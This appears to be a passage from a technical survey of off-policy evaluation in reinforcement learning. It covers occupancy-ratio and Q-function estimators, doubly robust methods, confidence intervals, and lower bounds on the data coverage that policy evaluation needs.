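Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, show that these methods are variants of one optimisation problem. Consider maximising Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) over all functions d that satisfy the flow equation. Only d_π satisfies it, so the maximum is the normalised value. Attaching a multiplier q(s, a) to the constraint for each pair, and writing d = νz, gives the *Lagrangian*

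(1−γ) E[ q(s_0, π) ] + E_ν[ z(s, a) ( r + γ q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ) ]

Its saddle point is at q = Q and z = w. The Q-function and the occupancy ratio are thus the primal and dual solutions of one linear program, which explains the symmetry between MWL and MQL.

The Lagrangian is hard to solve by gradient steps because it is linear in z and linear in q. For example, the function xy has its saddle point at x = y = 0. If we update x by gradient descent and y by gradient ascent simultaneously, both with step size 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01, so the distance grows by 64% after 100 steps. Adding a quadratic penalty creates curvature but can change the solution. A penalty on z leaves z = w, because w is the only function that satisfies the flow equation, but it distorts q. A penalty on q leaves q = Q but distorts z, unless we also remove the rewards from the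 objective.

DualDICE penalises z and omits the rewards. GenDICE and GradientDICE omit the rewards, penalise q and require the weights to average 1. MWL uses no penalty. Yang and colleagues tested many other combinations on a grid, Cartpole and Reacher. The best combination penalised z, kept the rewards, and required the weights to be nonnegative and average 1. Omitting either constraint made training less stable and estimates less accurate, even for γ below 1, where the flow equation already implies both.

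In these tests, averaging z times the reward was consistently more accurate than averaging q over the initial states. Estimates that combined z and q had higher variance than those from z alone. Multiplying the rewards by 10 or 100, or adding 5 or 10 to them, kept q from converging in the available number of steps but hardly affected z. Uehara and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Cartpole, where the fitted Q-function was best. They used kernel critics with a closed-form maximum, whereas Yang and colleagues trained both functions by gradient steps. Together, these results suggest that the training method matters at least as much as the choice between fitting the ratio and fitting the Q-function.

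### The choice of critics

If the critic class is too small, incorrect weights can have zero loss. With only constant critics in MWL, a weight of 1 everywhere has zero loss, and in the two-state example it gives an estimate of 5.

A critic class can also be too large. If the critics in MQL are all functions whose mean square is at most 1, the largest squared loss is the average squared Bellman error, which cannot be estimated from single transitions when there are many states. The bound of Uehara and colleagues for n transitions therefore contains a term that grows with the variety of products of fitted functions and critics. In the extreme case where they treat the whole history as the state and allow every function of it as a critic, MWL recovers the cumulative products of per-decision importance sampling and their exponential variance.

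Recovering the ratio requires stronger conditions on the critic class than estimating one value does. One known sufficient condition is that the class contains, up to scale, every candidate ratio's residual in the flow equation. This is a form of completeness, and it is hard to check. Adding candidate ratios may also require adding critics.

Most of these methods need a new optimisation for each target policy. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* avoids this for a family of policies that share a pretrained model. The occupancy ratio equals (1−γ) times the expected discounted number of future visits to (s, a), averaged over starting pairs and divided by ν(s, a). A *forward-backward* model approximates this density of visits by the inner product of two learned vectors, one for the starting pair and policy and one for the visited pair. This gives the ratio for any policy in the family without solving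 a saddle-point problem. The 2026 experiments used these ratios to adapt policies to new tasks, so they do not show how accurate the ratios would be for evaluation.

### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, remove the critics altogether. Their method, FORE, is a counterpart of fitted Q-evaluation for ratios. It starts from a constant weight of 1 and repeatedly applies the *adjoint Bellman update*, which inserts the current weights ω into the right-hand side of the flow equation and divides by ν:

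(Bω)(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) [ (1−γ) d_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) ω(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) ] / ν(s′, a′)

The update moves the logged state-action pairs, with their current weights, one step forward under the target policy, then mixes the result with a share 1−γ of draws from the initial distribution. The true ratio is the only function that it leaves unchanged.

The distance from the true ratio is measured by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

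D(ω ‖ w) = E_ν[ ω(s, a) log( ω(s, a)/w(s, a) ) ]

for nonnegative weights that average 1. It is zero if ω and w agree on the data and positive otherwise. Two facts show that it shrinks with every update. Moving two distributions through the same random transition cannot increase the divergence between them, because the transition can only blur their differences. Mixing both with the same fresh starts then reduces the divergence by at least a factor of γ. Since the update does not change w, it follows that

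D(Bω ‖ w) ≤ γ D(ω ‖ w)

In the two-state example, two exact updates are enough:

| Updates | ω(H, 1) | ω(H, 0) | ω(L, 1) | ω(L, 0) | D(ω ‖ w) | Estimate of J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.753 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.320 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.916 | 0.324 | 0.684 | 0.076 | 0 | 8.1 |

The first update gives the actions their target probabilities. The next state depends only on the action, so the second update also gives the states their correct weights. In most processes, the ratio converges more gradually. The first update reduces the divergence but moves the value estimate away from 8.1. The guarantee applies to the weights and only bounds the value error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the normalised value is at most √(D/2). After one update, this bound is 0.40 and the actual error is 0.36.

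### Why realizability is enough

With many states, one cannot compute Bω at every pair. FORE therefore fits a function h from a chosen class and sets the new weight to e^h/E_ν[e^h], which is positive and averages 1. It chooses the h whose weights have the smallest KL divergence from the exact update. In this divergence, h appears only through the logarithm of E_ν[e^h] and the average of h under the updated distribution. The analyst can therefore minimise

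log E_ν[ e^h(s, a) ] − (1−γ) E[ h(s_0, π) ] − γ E_ν[ ω(s, a) h(s′, π) ]

Every average is taken over logged transitions or starting states. The objective is convex in h and has no inner maximisation. One can fit h with standard tools such as boosted trees or neural networks.

This step is a projection onto the class of ratios. If the class of functions h is convex and contains the logarithm of w, the projection cannot increase the divergence from w. The exact update reduces that divergence by a factor of γ, so the fitted update reduces it by at least as much, even if the exact update lies outside the class. Unweighted fitted Q-evaluation lacks this property because its update and its regression are stable in different measures.

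The two-state example shows the difference when the candidate weights are w^θ for θ from 0 to 1, rescaled to average 1. This class contains the constant weight and the true ratio, but not the exact first update in the table. The value estimates from the projected updates nevertheless rise through 5, 6.75, 7.56 and 7.90 towards 8.1.

If the class does not contain the true ratio w, the remaining divergence is at most a constant times the smallest divergence between the class and w, divided by 1−γ. Sampling error adds another term, which for d linear features shrinks roughly as d/n. The finite-sample theorem guarantees a slower reduction of the initial error, by a factor of (1+γ)/2 per iteration. At γ = 0.99 with 10,000 transitions, the number of iterations suggested by van der Laan and Kallus comes to about 1,840, each requiring a separate fit.

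The theorems also require the ratio w to be positive throughout the data, because FORE models its logarithm. A deterministic target policy gives zero weight to every logged action it would not take, so the analyst must first remove those transitions. As with weighted fitted Q-evaluation, the theorems do not apply to ordinary neural networks. Van der Laan and Kallus add that with weak overlap, the ratio may be harder to estimate than the Q-function. The guarantees described here assume full coverage, and a later section describes a variant for incomplete coverage.

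### Experiments with FORE

Van der Laan and Kallus designed two tests in which the ratio class contained the true ratio and the value class contained the true Q-function, but neither class was complete. In one, a seven-state process based on Baird's example with γ = 0.95 and exact expectations, FORE converged to the true ratio, but each iteration of linear fitted Q-evaluation multiplied the error by 2.10. Weighting the regression by the FORE ratio reduced this factor to 0.80.

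The other test had continuous states and actions with Gaussian noise. The table gives the root mean squared error of the value over 300 logs of 10,000 transitions each.

| Method | Function used for the value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MQL | Q-function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by FORE | Q-function | 0.052 |
| MWL | Ratio | 0.319 |
| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 |
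| Unweighted linear fitted Q-evaluation | Q-function | 41,800 |

FORE had the most accurate ratio at every sample size, but MWL gave a better value estimate. A value estimate depends only on ratio errors that are correlated with the reward, and MWL's critics target these errors. Here the FORE ratio was about eight times as useful for weighting a regression as for weighting rewards directly. MQL did better still without an estimated ratio, but its critic class had been tuned favourably. In both tests, the methods used function classes that contained the right answer, so the results support the theory but do not show how FORE would perform on real logs. When van der Laan and Kallus varied γ, the errors of the three ratio estimators grew roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, while MQL and weighted fitted Q-evaluation were less sensitive to it.

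## Combined estimators and confidence intervals, from 2015

A fitted Q-function gives a biased value estimate if its function class is wrong, and so does a fitted occupancy ratio. But each can correct the other's errors. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from the value that a fitted Q-function q̂ gives at the start, and add an average of its temporal-difference errors weighted by a fitted ratio ŵ:

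Ĵ = E[ q̂(s_0, π) ] + 1/(1−γ) × (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(s_i, a_i) [ r_i + γ q̂(s_i′, π) − q̂(s_i, a_i) ]

The second term estimates the error of the first. Kallus and Uehara call the method *double reinforcement learning* (DRL) because it learns two functions. The formula multiplied by 1−γ is the Lagrangian of the previous section, but q̂ and ŵ can come from any method and need not form a saddle point. The step-wise doubly robust estimator has a similar form, with cumulative products of action ratios in place of ŵ.

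### Why one correct function is enough

Suppose q̂ and ŵ were fitted to other data, so that we can treat them as fixed. Let δ̂(s, a) be the average temporal-difference error of q̂ given s and a. As the previous section showed for minimax Q-function learning, weighting these errors by the true ratio gives the error of the start value:

E_ν[ w δ̂ ] = (1−γ) ( J(π) − E[ q̂(s_0, π) ] )

The estimator uses ŵ instead of w, so its bias is

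E[Ĵ] − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E_ν[ (ŵ − w) δ̂ ]

This is zero if ŵ = w. To see what happens when q̂ is correct, let e = Q − q̂ and subtract the Bellman equation from the definition of δ̂:

δ̂(s, a) = e(s, a) − γ E[ e(s′, π) | s, a ]

If q̂ = Q, then e and δ̂ are zero everywhere, and the bias is zero for any ŵ. An estimator is called *doubly robust* if it is correct when either of two fitted functions is correct.

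If both ŵ and q̂ are wrong, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the bias by 1/(1−γ) times the root mean square of ŵ − w times the root mean square of δ̂. The root mean square of δ̂ is at most 1+γ times the largest error of q̂, so the bias is at most (1+γ)/(1−γ) times the product of the root mean square error of ŵ and the largest error of q̂.

The true value in the two-state example is 8.1. Suppose q̂ is too low by a fraction t everywhere, and ŵ lies a fraction t of the way from the true ratio to a constant weight of 1. The combined estimate then has a bias of −3.1t², while the biases of the separate estimates are proportional to t.

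| Fraction t | From q̂ alone | From ŵ alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 6.55 | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 6.48 | 7.48 | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 7.29 | 7.79 | 8.07 |

### Cross-fitting and convergence rates

The argument above fails if we fit q̂ and check it on the same transitions. Suppose q̂ comes from LSTDQ and ŵ is a weighted sum of the same features. LSTDQ chooses q̂ so that the product of each feature and the temporal-difference error averages to zero over the log. The correction on that log is therefore exactly zero, however wrong q̂ is.

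*Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the log in half, as Jiang and Li suggested for the step-wise estimator. The q̂ and ŵ estimated on each half are used for the correction on the other. With several trajectories, each trajectory stays within one half. For a single long trajectory, Kallus and Uehara split time into four blocks and estimate the functions for each block on a non-adjacent block, so that the two are nearly independent. Without cross-fitting, their theorems require additional limits on the complexity of the function classes.

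Sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so the bias becomes negligible if the product of the two functions' errors shrinks faster than that, which is guaranteed if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The theorems also require w to be bounded. An estimate based on q̂ or ŵ alone generally requires its function to converge at the n^(−1/2) rate, which flexible methods such as neural networks seldom reach.

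Even a rate of n^(−1/4) can be hard to achieve. In *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) consider a Q-function with d state variables and smoothness β, which is roughly the number of its bounded derivatives. A neural network's error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is faster than n^(−1/4) only if β exceeds d/2. With the 14 time-varying measurements in the septic shock study, β would have to exceed 7. Shi and colleagues expect the ratio to be even harder to learn.

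### The efficiency bound

The *efficiency bound* is the smallest variance, multiplied by n, that an estimator can have in large samples if it must also work in all processes close to the true one. The second condition excludes estimators such as one that always answers 8.1. For J(π), with a known starting distribution, the bound is

1/(1−γ)² × E_ν[ w(s, a)² ( r + γ Q(s′, π) − Q(s, a) )² ]

This is the variance of one term of the correction when both functions are exact. Only the randomness of rewards and next states contributes, and it counts most for states and actions that are more frequent under the target policy than in the logged data. Kallus and Uehara prove that cross-fitted DRL reaches the bound under the conditions above, and that knowing the behaviour policy does not lower the bound. If the starting distribution is unknown and V must be averaged over sampled starting states, the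 variance of V(s_0) adds a term.

In the two-state example, the state and action determine the reward and next state, so the bound is zero. Suppose we add noise with variance 1 to every reward. The temporal-difference error of the true Q-function is then the noise, and the bound is 100 × E_ν[w²] = 227. With 10,000 transitions the standard error is √(227/10,000), or about 0.15. The average of the rewards weighted by the exact ratios would have a higher variance, about 377/n, because the product of w and the mean reward also varies between transitions.

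The bound depends on the assumptions about the process, and Kallus and Uehara also derive it under weaker ones. If rewards and next states may depend on the whole history, the bound for the noisy example is infinite, because each step contributes 1.33 times as much as the one before, as in per-decision importance sampling. If the process is Markov but its reward and transition distributions may change at every step, the bound is about 13/N for N trajectories that start in L, whatever their length. If those distributions are constant, the analyst can pool all steps, and 1,000 steps per trajectory then reduce the variance to about 0.23/N.

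### How the combination performed

Kallus and Uehara tested double robustness on the taxi task with γ = 0.98 and a single trajectory of 50,000 to 400,000 steps. They corrupted either the fitted Q-function or the fitted ratio by adding random noise with mean 1. At 400,000 steps, DRL had the lowest mean squared error in every setting. With shorter trajectories, the estimator that used only the ratio sometimes had lower error than DRL when the ratio was uncorrupted and the two policies overlapped well.

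On Cartpole, they trained neural networks for both functions on 50 to 400 trajectories of 1,000 steps. DRL again had the lowest error, except in one case where the Q-function alone did better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, combining the two functions had raised the variance, probably because training them jointly made their errors correlated. Double robustness does not guarantee a smaller error on a given log, because a poor ŵ can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

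### Restricting the Q-function

An estimator can have a variance below the efficiency bound if it relies on stronger assumptions about the process. In the two-state example with noisy rewards, the three-feature LSTDQ estimate has a variance of 202/n instead of 227/n. The gain is much larger if overlap is poor. When the log lacks the pair (H, 1) and contains the other three pairs equally often, the unrestricted bound is infinite, but the three-feature estimate has a variance of about 591/n.

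*Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for estimating long-term effects from short experiments. A streaming service might test a new recommendation algorithm for a month to estimate its effect on subscriptions over a year. Randomisation ensures overlap in the treatment, but a month of data may contain few of the states that users reach after long exposure. The occupancy ratios then become large and unrestricted DRL becomes unstable.

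Earlier work on this problem assumed that both rewards and transitions were linear in known features. Van der Laan and colleagues restrict only the Q-function, to a class that can be infinite-dimensional and need not contain the true Q-function. The estimator targets the policy value implied by the function in the class that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation, measured by a weighted average of squared violations. If the class contains Q, this value is J(π). Otherwise, the difference from J(π) is again bounded by the product of the class's error in approximating Q and a companion class's error in approximating the function needed for the correction.

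The method is "automatic" because it learns the correction function from data by solving a minimax problem, so it doesn't need a separate formula for each quantity of interest. It works for any average that is linear in Q, such as the difference between two treatments' long-run effects. If the function class assumed for Q might be wrong, the estimator needs an additional correction that ordinary DRL lacks. If the class is right, weighting violations of the Bellman equation by the inverse of their variance gives the estimator the lowest variance possible under that restriction.

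### Intervals from the normal approximation

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of hypothetical logs. The share actually captured is the interval's *coverage probability*, which is unrelated to how well the data cover the target policy's states. The simplest interval for DRL is

Ĵ ± 1.96 √(V̂/n)

where V̂ is the sample variance of the individual correction terms. In the noisy two-state example with 10,000 transitions, it extends about 0.30 to either side of the estimate. No interval can be reliably narrower in large samples without further assumptions.

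This interval is valid only if the bias is much smaller than the standard error. Shi and colleagues illustrated this with three states on a circle, γ = 0.95 and trajectories of 50 steps. They added artificial errors of known size to the true Q-function and ratio. The 90% DRL intervals had the right coverage when these errors shrank as n^(−1/2), but not when they shrank as n^(−1/4) or n^(−1/6).

### Concentration bounds on trajectory weights

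In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted a lower bound on the value that holds with at least 95% probability at any sample size, not only in the limit. They assume independent trajectories of limited length, known behaviour probabilities and returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but they don't require the process to be Markov.

They start from trajectory importance sampling, which averages weighted returns. If no weighted return can exceed b, Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

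average − b √( ln(20) / (2n) )

The confidence bound is loose when b, the upper limit on the weighted return, is large. In a simplified version of the hill-climbing car task, with 20 steps per trajectory, b was about 2.5 billion, while the largest weighted return among 100,000 trajectories was 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that cannot be negative. An inequality that uses the sample variance raised the bound only to about −130,000.

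Thomas and colleagues solve the problem by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the new mean is also valid for the original one. Because weighted returns are never negative, their range is then c instead of b. They choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In the car task, the best threshold was about 100, and the lower bound was 0.154.

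Another experiment tested the method on a simulator of advertising choices, fitted to data from a large company's website. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and a new policy averaged 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 after two million trajectories and 0.0803 after five million. Both bounds exceeded the existing policy's average, which was enough to show an improvement, but few applications have so many trajectories.

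The guarantee remains valid at long horizons, but the bound becomes useless. In the two-state example, per-decision importance sampling has a standard error above 400 with 10,000 transitions (200 trajectories of 50 steps). If the sample lacks the rare trajectories that carry most of the weight, the truncated average will be close to zero, and so will the lower bound.

### Series-based value inference

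Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-Horizon Settings*, build a confidence interval from the Q-function alone, without needing the behaviour policy or the occupancy ratio. They apply LSTDQ with L smooth basis functions per action, such as splines, and let L grow with the amount of data. The value estimate is linear in the fitted coefficients, so its standard error follows from their estimated covariance matrix.

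Shi and colleagues' method works if either the number of trajectories or their length grows. This matters for data such as the OhioT1DM records, which cover eight weeks for each of only six people with type 1 diabetes. Shi and colleagues estimated a separate insulin policy for each person and compared its value with that of the person's actual treatment, using γ = 0.5. All the estimated differences favoured the new policies, but only some of the intervals excluded zero.

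The method mainly assumes that the error from approximating Q with L functions is negligible compared with the sampling error. This requires a large L, but stable estimation requires L to stay well below the square root of the number of transitions. Both are possible only if the smoothness of the rewards and transition densities exceeds the number of state variables. The method is therefore best suited to problems with few state variables, while DRL is best suited to problems with many.

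In simulations by Shi and colleagues, the series intervals had the intended coverage probability in all cases. The DRL interval covered the true value much less often than intended in a task where an agent walks along a cliff and returns to the start whenever it falls off or reaches the goal. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a failure of ergodicity, the condition that the starting state's influence fades over time. They also prove that the series estimator has a strictly lower variance than DRL, and so a narrower interval, when the behavior and target policies do not depend on the state and some further conditions hold.

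Analysts often want to evaluate a policy on the same log they used to learn it. If several policies are equally good, the learned policy can keep switching between them as data accumulate, which invalidates the usual standard error. The 2020 paper's remedy is to divide the log into ordered blocks, learn a policy from all blocks so far, evaluate it on the next block, and average the results with weights inversely proportional to their standard errors.

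### Higher-order debiasing

The 2021 method of Shi and colleagues keeps the DRL estimator but first corrects the fitted Q-function at every state-action pair. Q(s, a) is the value of a process that starts with the pair (s, a), so each starting pair has its own occupancy ratio, τ. The method adds an average of τ̂ times the temporal-difference errors to q̂(s, a), then uses this corrected Q-function in place of q̂ in the DRL formula.

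The bias is now of the order of the product of the errors in q̂, ŵ and τ̂, and it vanishes in large samples if any one of the three is consistently estimated. Each error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/6). If τ̂ in the two-state example also lies a fraction t of the way from the true τ to 1, the bias is −3.1t³, which is −0.003 at t = 0.1, compared with −0.031 for DRL. Each repetition of the correction adds another factor to the product, so enough repetitions can in theory compensate for arbitrarily slow convergence, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of repetitions.

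Shi and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole (γ = 0.98) and on a simulation of diabetes treatment (γ = 0.95), with 200 logs per setting. Their intervals achieved the intended coverage probability in every setting and were slightly wider than the DRL intervals, which did not achieve it. The point estimates had less bias than those of DRL but a similar root mean squared error. The method's weakness is τ, which depends on two state-action pairs and may be much harder to learn than w. Shi and colleagues did not check how accurately they estimated τ.

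### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) bases its interval on how much the value estimate could change if the log had been slightly different. It gives the logged transitions unequal weights, then solves for the occupancy ratio and the value in the reweighted log. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value over all weightings within a certain distance of equal weights. In practice, the method finds each end by solving an optimisation problem instead of trying every weighting.

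This technique is called *empirical likelihood*. The permitted distance is ξ/n, where ξ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (3.84 for a 95% interval). The lower end also solves a *robust* optimisation problem, since it is the value in the least favourable log within that distance. CoinDICE does not need the behaviour policy. Its guarantee assumes independent transitions, a unique solution and features that can represent the true Q-function. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound, but found it conservative and used the large-sample version in their tests.

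On a small grid and the taxi task, with γ = 0.99, CoinDICE intervals were narrower than intervals from trajectory weights, and their coverage was closer to the intended probability. On Reacher, with neural networks and 25 trajectories of 100 steps, their coverage was below the intended probability. Coverage on Reacher was measured against the median estimate from many networks trained on the same kind of data, rather than the policy's true value, so the test could not detect an error that all the networks shared.

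In the 2021 experiments of Shi and colleagues, CoinDICE gave the narrowest intervals, but their coverage probability was well below the intended level in every setting. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that transitions are independent, since successive transitions in a trajectory are related. Intervals based on trajectory weights were much wider than those from Shi and colleagues' own method, and the version that used resampling still missed the true value too often.

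### What an interval leaves out

These intervals account only for sampling error, so if the function class is wrong, a larger log narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the noisy two-state example, LSTDQ with a constant as its only feature gives 5.0 ± 0.22 from 10,000 transitions, but the true value is 8.1. Dai and colleagues bound this *approximation error* for the normalised value by twice the largest distance between Q and the best combination of features, then leave the error out of their analysis. That distance is unknown in practice. For the restricted estimator of van der Laan and colleagues, a valid interval is for the value of the best-fitting function in the class, which may be far from J(π).

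No interval accounts for outcomes in states that the log does not contain. For example, when the log lacks (H, 1), the three-feature estimate has an interval around 8.1. If the mean reward for that pair were 2 instead of 1, the log and the interval would stay the same, but the true value would be about 15.4. The interval for the vasopressin rule also does not account for hidden causes of both treatment and outcome.

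The stated probability also holds only for a single analysis chosen in advance. Analysts usually try several estimators, feature sets and training settings. If five independent 95% intervals were each valid, the chance that all five contained the true value would be 77%. Intervals computed from one log are not independent, but reporting the one that looks most plausible or most favourable still invalidates the stated 95% probability. Cross-fitting does not prevent this, because the analyst chooses after seeing results from the whole log.

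## What the data must cover, from 2020

How much of the target policy's behaviour a log must contain depends on the estimator and the analyst's assumptions about the Q-function. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that sometimes no method can find the policy's value from a reasonable amount of data, even when the log contains everything the target policy would encounter and the function class contains the true Q-function. Researchers have since proved this and worked out which further assumptions make evaluation possible.

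### Four conditions, from strict to mild

**Bounded action ratios** means that π(a | s)/b(a | s) is at most some constant C in every state. Trajectory importance sampling, its per-decision form, the step-wise doubly robust estimator and the state-ratio method rely on this condition. It is strict because it must hold in each state separately, but it does not keep the two policies' state frequencies close over long horizons, as Hallak and Mannor showed with a row of 100 states.

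A **bounded occupancy ratio** means that w(s, a) is at most C for every state-action pair. The smallest such C is the *concentrability coefficient*. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this coefficient matters when nothing links one state to another. If a pair's reward could be either +1 or −1, the analyst has to see that pair at least once, which takes about 1/ν(s, a) transitions. The standard guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and double reinforcement learning assume a bounded ratio.

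**A finite second moment.** The second moment of w over the data, E_ν[w²], equals the average of w under the target policy's occupancy, so it never exceeds the largest ratio and can be much smaller. For example, a state-action pair that takes up one ten-thousandth of the target policy's time and one millionth of the data has a ratio of 100 but adds only 0.01 to the second moment. The second moment governs the variance of weighted rewards and of double reinforcement learning when the noise is equally large everywhere.

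**Coverage of the average features.** Let φ_π be the average feature vector under the target policy's occupancy, and let Σ = E_ν[φφᵀ]. The condition is that

φ_πᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_π

is small. It equals the second moment of the best approximation to w by a weighted sum of the features, so it is at most E_ν[w²]. LSTDQ and linear FQE need only this condition if the features are Bellman complete.

The two-state example with three features shows how much the conditions can differ. In the last column, the behaviour policy never chooses action 1 in state H, and the other three state-action pairs are equally common.

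| Quantity | Full log | Log without (H, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest action ratio | 1.80 | infinite |
| Largest occupancy ratio | 2.92 | infinite |
| Second moment of w | 2.27 | infinite |
| Average-feature coverage | 2.02 | 5.91 |

### Features covered, value unknown

In ordinary regression, a realizable linear class and well-covered features are enough for accurate predictions anywhere. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that these assumptions are not enough for policy evaluation. The idea is easiest to see in the two-state version that Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) constructed for discounted rewards in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*.

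In one example, an entry state gives no reward and leads to a final state, which repeats forever and gives reward r at each step. There is one action, and the log contains only transitions from the entry state. The single feature is γ in the entry state and 1 in the final state. The entry state's value is γ times the final state's, so the true value function is linear in the feature whatever r is. The average squared feature in the log is γ², which is close to its maximum of 1 when γ is close to 1, so the feature is well covered by the usual standard for regression. But r cannot be estimated from the log, however many transitions it contains. At γ = 0.9, with r between 0 and 1, the entry state's value could be anything from 0 to 9.

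Realizability does not help here because it implies only that one value is γ times the other, which already follows from the logged transition. For LSTDQ, the matrix A is γ(γ − γ) = 0, so Aθ = b has no unique solution.

The original construction has a fixed horizon of H levels and requires a more involved argument. Each level has d/2 ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 leads to the special state of the next level, and action 2 leads from an ordinary state to the matching ordinary state in the next level. The log contains each ordinary state-action pair equally often and no special states. Each of these pairs has its own feature, so the log covers all d directions equally well, which is the best coverage possible.

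The feature vector of a special state is the sum of the d/2 vectors for action 1, divided by √(d/2). By linearity, the value of a special state is √(d/2) times the value of action 1 in an ordinary state of the same level. That action's value equals the value of the next special state, so the factor compounds from level to level. The process starts in the first special state, whose value is either 0 or 1. With d = 20 and H = 10, a value of 1 corresponds to an average reward of 0.00001 in the ordinary states of the last level, where single rewards are +1 or −1. Distinguishing this average from zero takes on the order of 10^10 samples. In general, the number of samples grows as (d/2)^H, even though there are only two actions and the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features.

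Wang and colleagues point out that backward least-squares regression is unbiased in this setting, so its error is entirely variance. They also show that the error bound grows by only a modest factor at each level if the features one step ahead under the target policy are never much more spread out than the logged features. These factors still multiply across levels, a growth that completeness prevents.

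### State-action pairs covered, value unknown

In both constructions, the target policy visits states missing from the log. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evaluation can fail even without such gaps. They constructed discounted processes in which no policy's occupancy ratio exceeds 16 and the function class has only two members, one of which is the true Q-function.

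From the start state, the target policy moves to one of many intermediate states, but only to those in a hidden subset, the "planted" states. A planted state leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. X, Y and Z repeat forever, and pay 1, 0 and α/β per step. All intermediate states therefore have the same value, and the Q-function gives no hint as to which of them are planted. The process is one of two types:

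| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a planted state (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unplanted state (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the target policy at γ = 0.9 | 2.025 | 4.05 |

The log samples all intermediate states equally. In either type, 1/8 of these transitions lead to X, 1/2 to Y and 3/8 to Z. The reward in Z would distinguish the types, but the log contains no transitions that start in Z. Coverage does not require them, because no policy can reach Z from the start state. Only repeated visits to the same intermediate state give information about the type, and these are rare when there are many such states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of transitions needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of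 states can be arbitrarily large.

They call the cause *over-coverage*. If the log contained only the intermediate states that the target policy can reach, the share of them leading to X would give α directly. The log also contains unreachable states, and the problem is hard because the analyst cannot tell them apart from the reachable ones. LSTDQ with the two candidate functions as features fails even with unlimited data, because both functions satisfy the Bellman equation on average over the log, which makes A singular.

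A second construction addresses the possible objection that a real log never contains unreachable states. Its data come from a mixture of policies, and every state is reachable. The unplanted states of one layer lead to the planted states of the next, so Z is extremely rare in both the log and the target policy's trajectories. The number of transitions needed then grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

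### Whether whole trajectories help

Jia and colleagues noted that the data in that second construction come only from the first two steps of trajectories. Real logs usually record whole trajectories, which contain more information than separate transitions. But they proved that, for problems with a fixed horizon of H steps, even whole trajectories from a single behaviour policy are not enough in the worst case.

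In their argument, the analyst knows only that the function class is realizable. If every candidate function gives two states the same values, and each state occurs at most once in the log, the analyst has no basis for treating the states differently, so the best option is to merge them. The merged process moves between groups of states with transition probabilities averaged over each group's logged members. *Aggregated concentrability* compares how often the target policy would visit each group in this merged process with how often the group occurs in the log.

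In Foster and colleagues' construction, the merged intermediate states lead to Z with probability 3/8, and the log has no data from Z. Aggregated concentrability is therefore infinite, although the ordinary coefficient is at most 16.

Jia and colleagues give an example in which data from an ordinary policy produces the gap. Each step has three states. Under the target policy, state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to state 3, where the process stays. The behaviour policy rarely takes the target policy's action, and its usual action moves about half of the trajectories in states 1 and 2 to state 3 at each step. The largest occupancy ratio grows no faster than H³.

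Now suppose the candidate functions do not distinguish state 1 from state 2. State 1 is much more common in the log, so the merged state appears to lead back to itself almost every time under the target policy. For H = 50, the merged process has at least a 2.5% probability of still being in that state at the last step, but fewer than one in 10^15 logged trajectories are in it at that step.

In the hard problems built from this example, an analyst with whole trajectories could see where two successive actions lead and work out the answer. Jia and colleagues prevent this by inserting many copies of each step. In a copy, one action keeps the current state, and the other redraws it from the log's distribution for that step. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so it almost certainly redraws the state at least once, which removes the connection between successive original steps.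 The target policy never redraws, so its value stays the same. With two actions and two candidate functions, the number of trajectories needed still grows exponentially with H.

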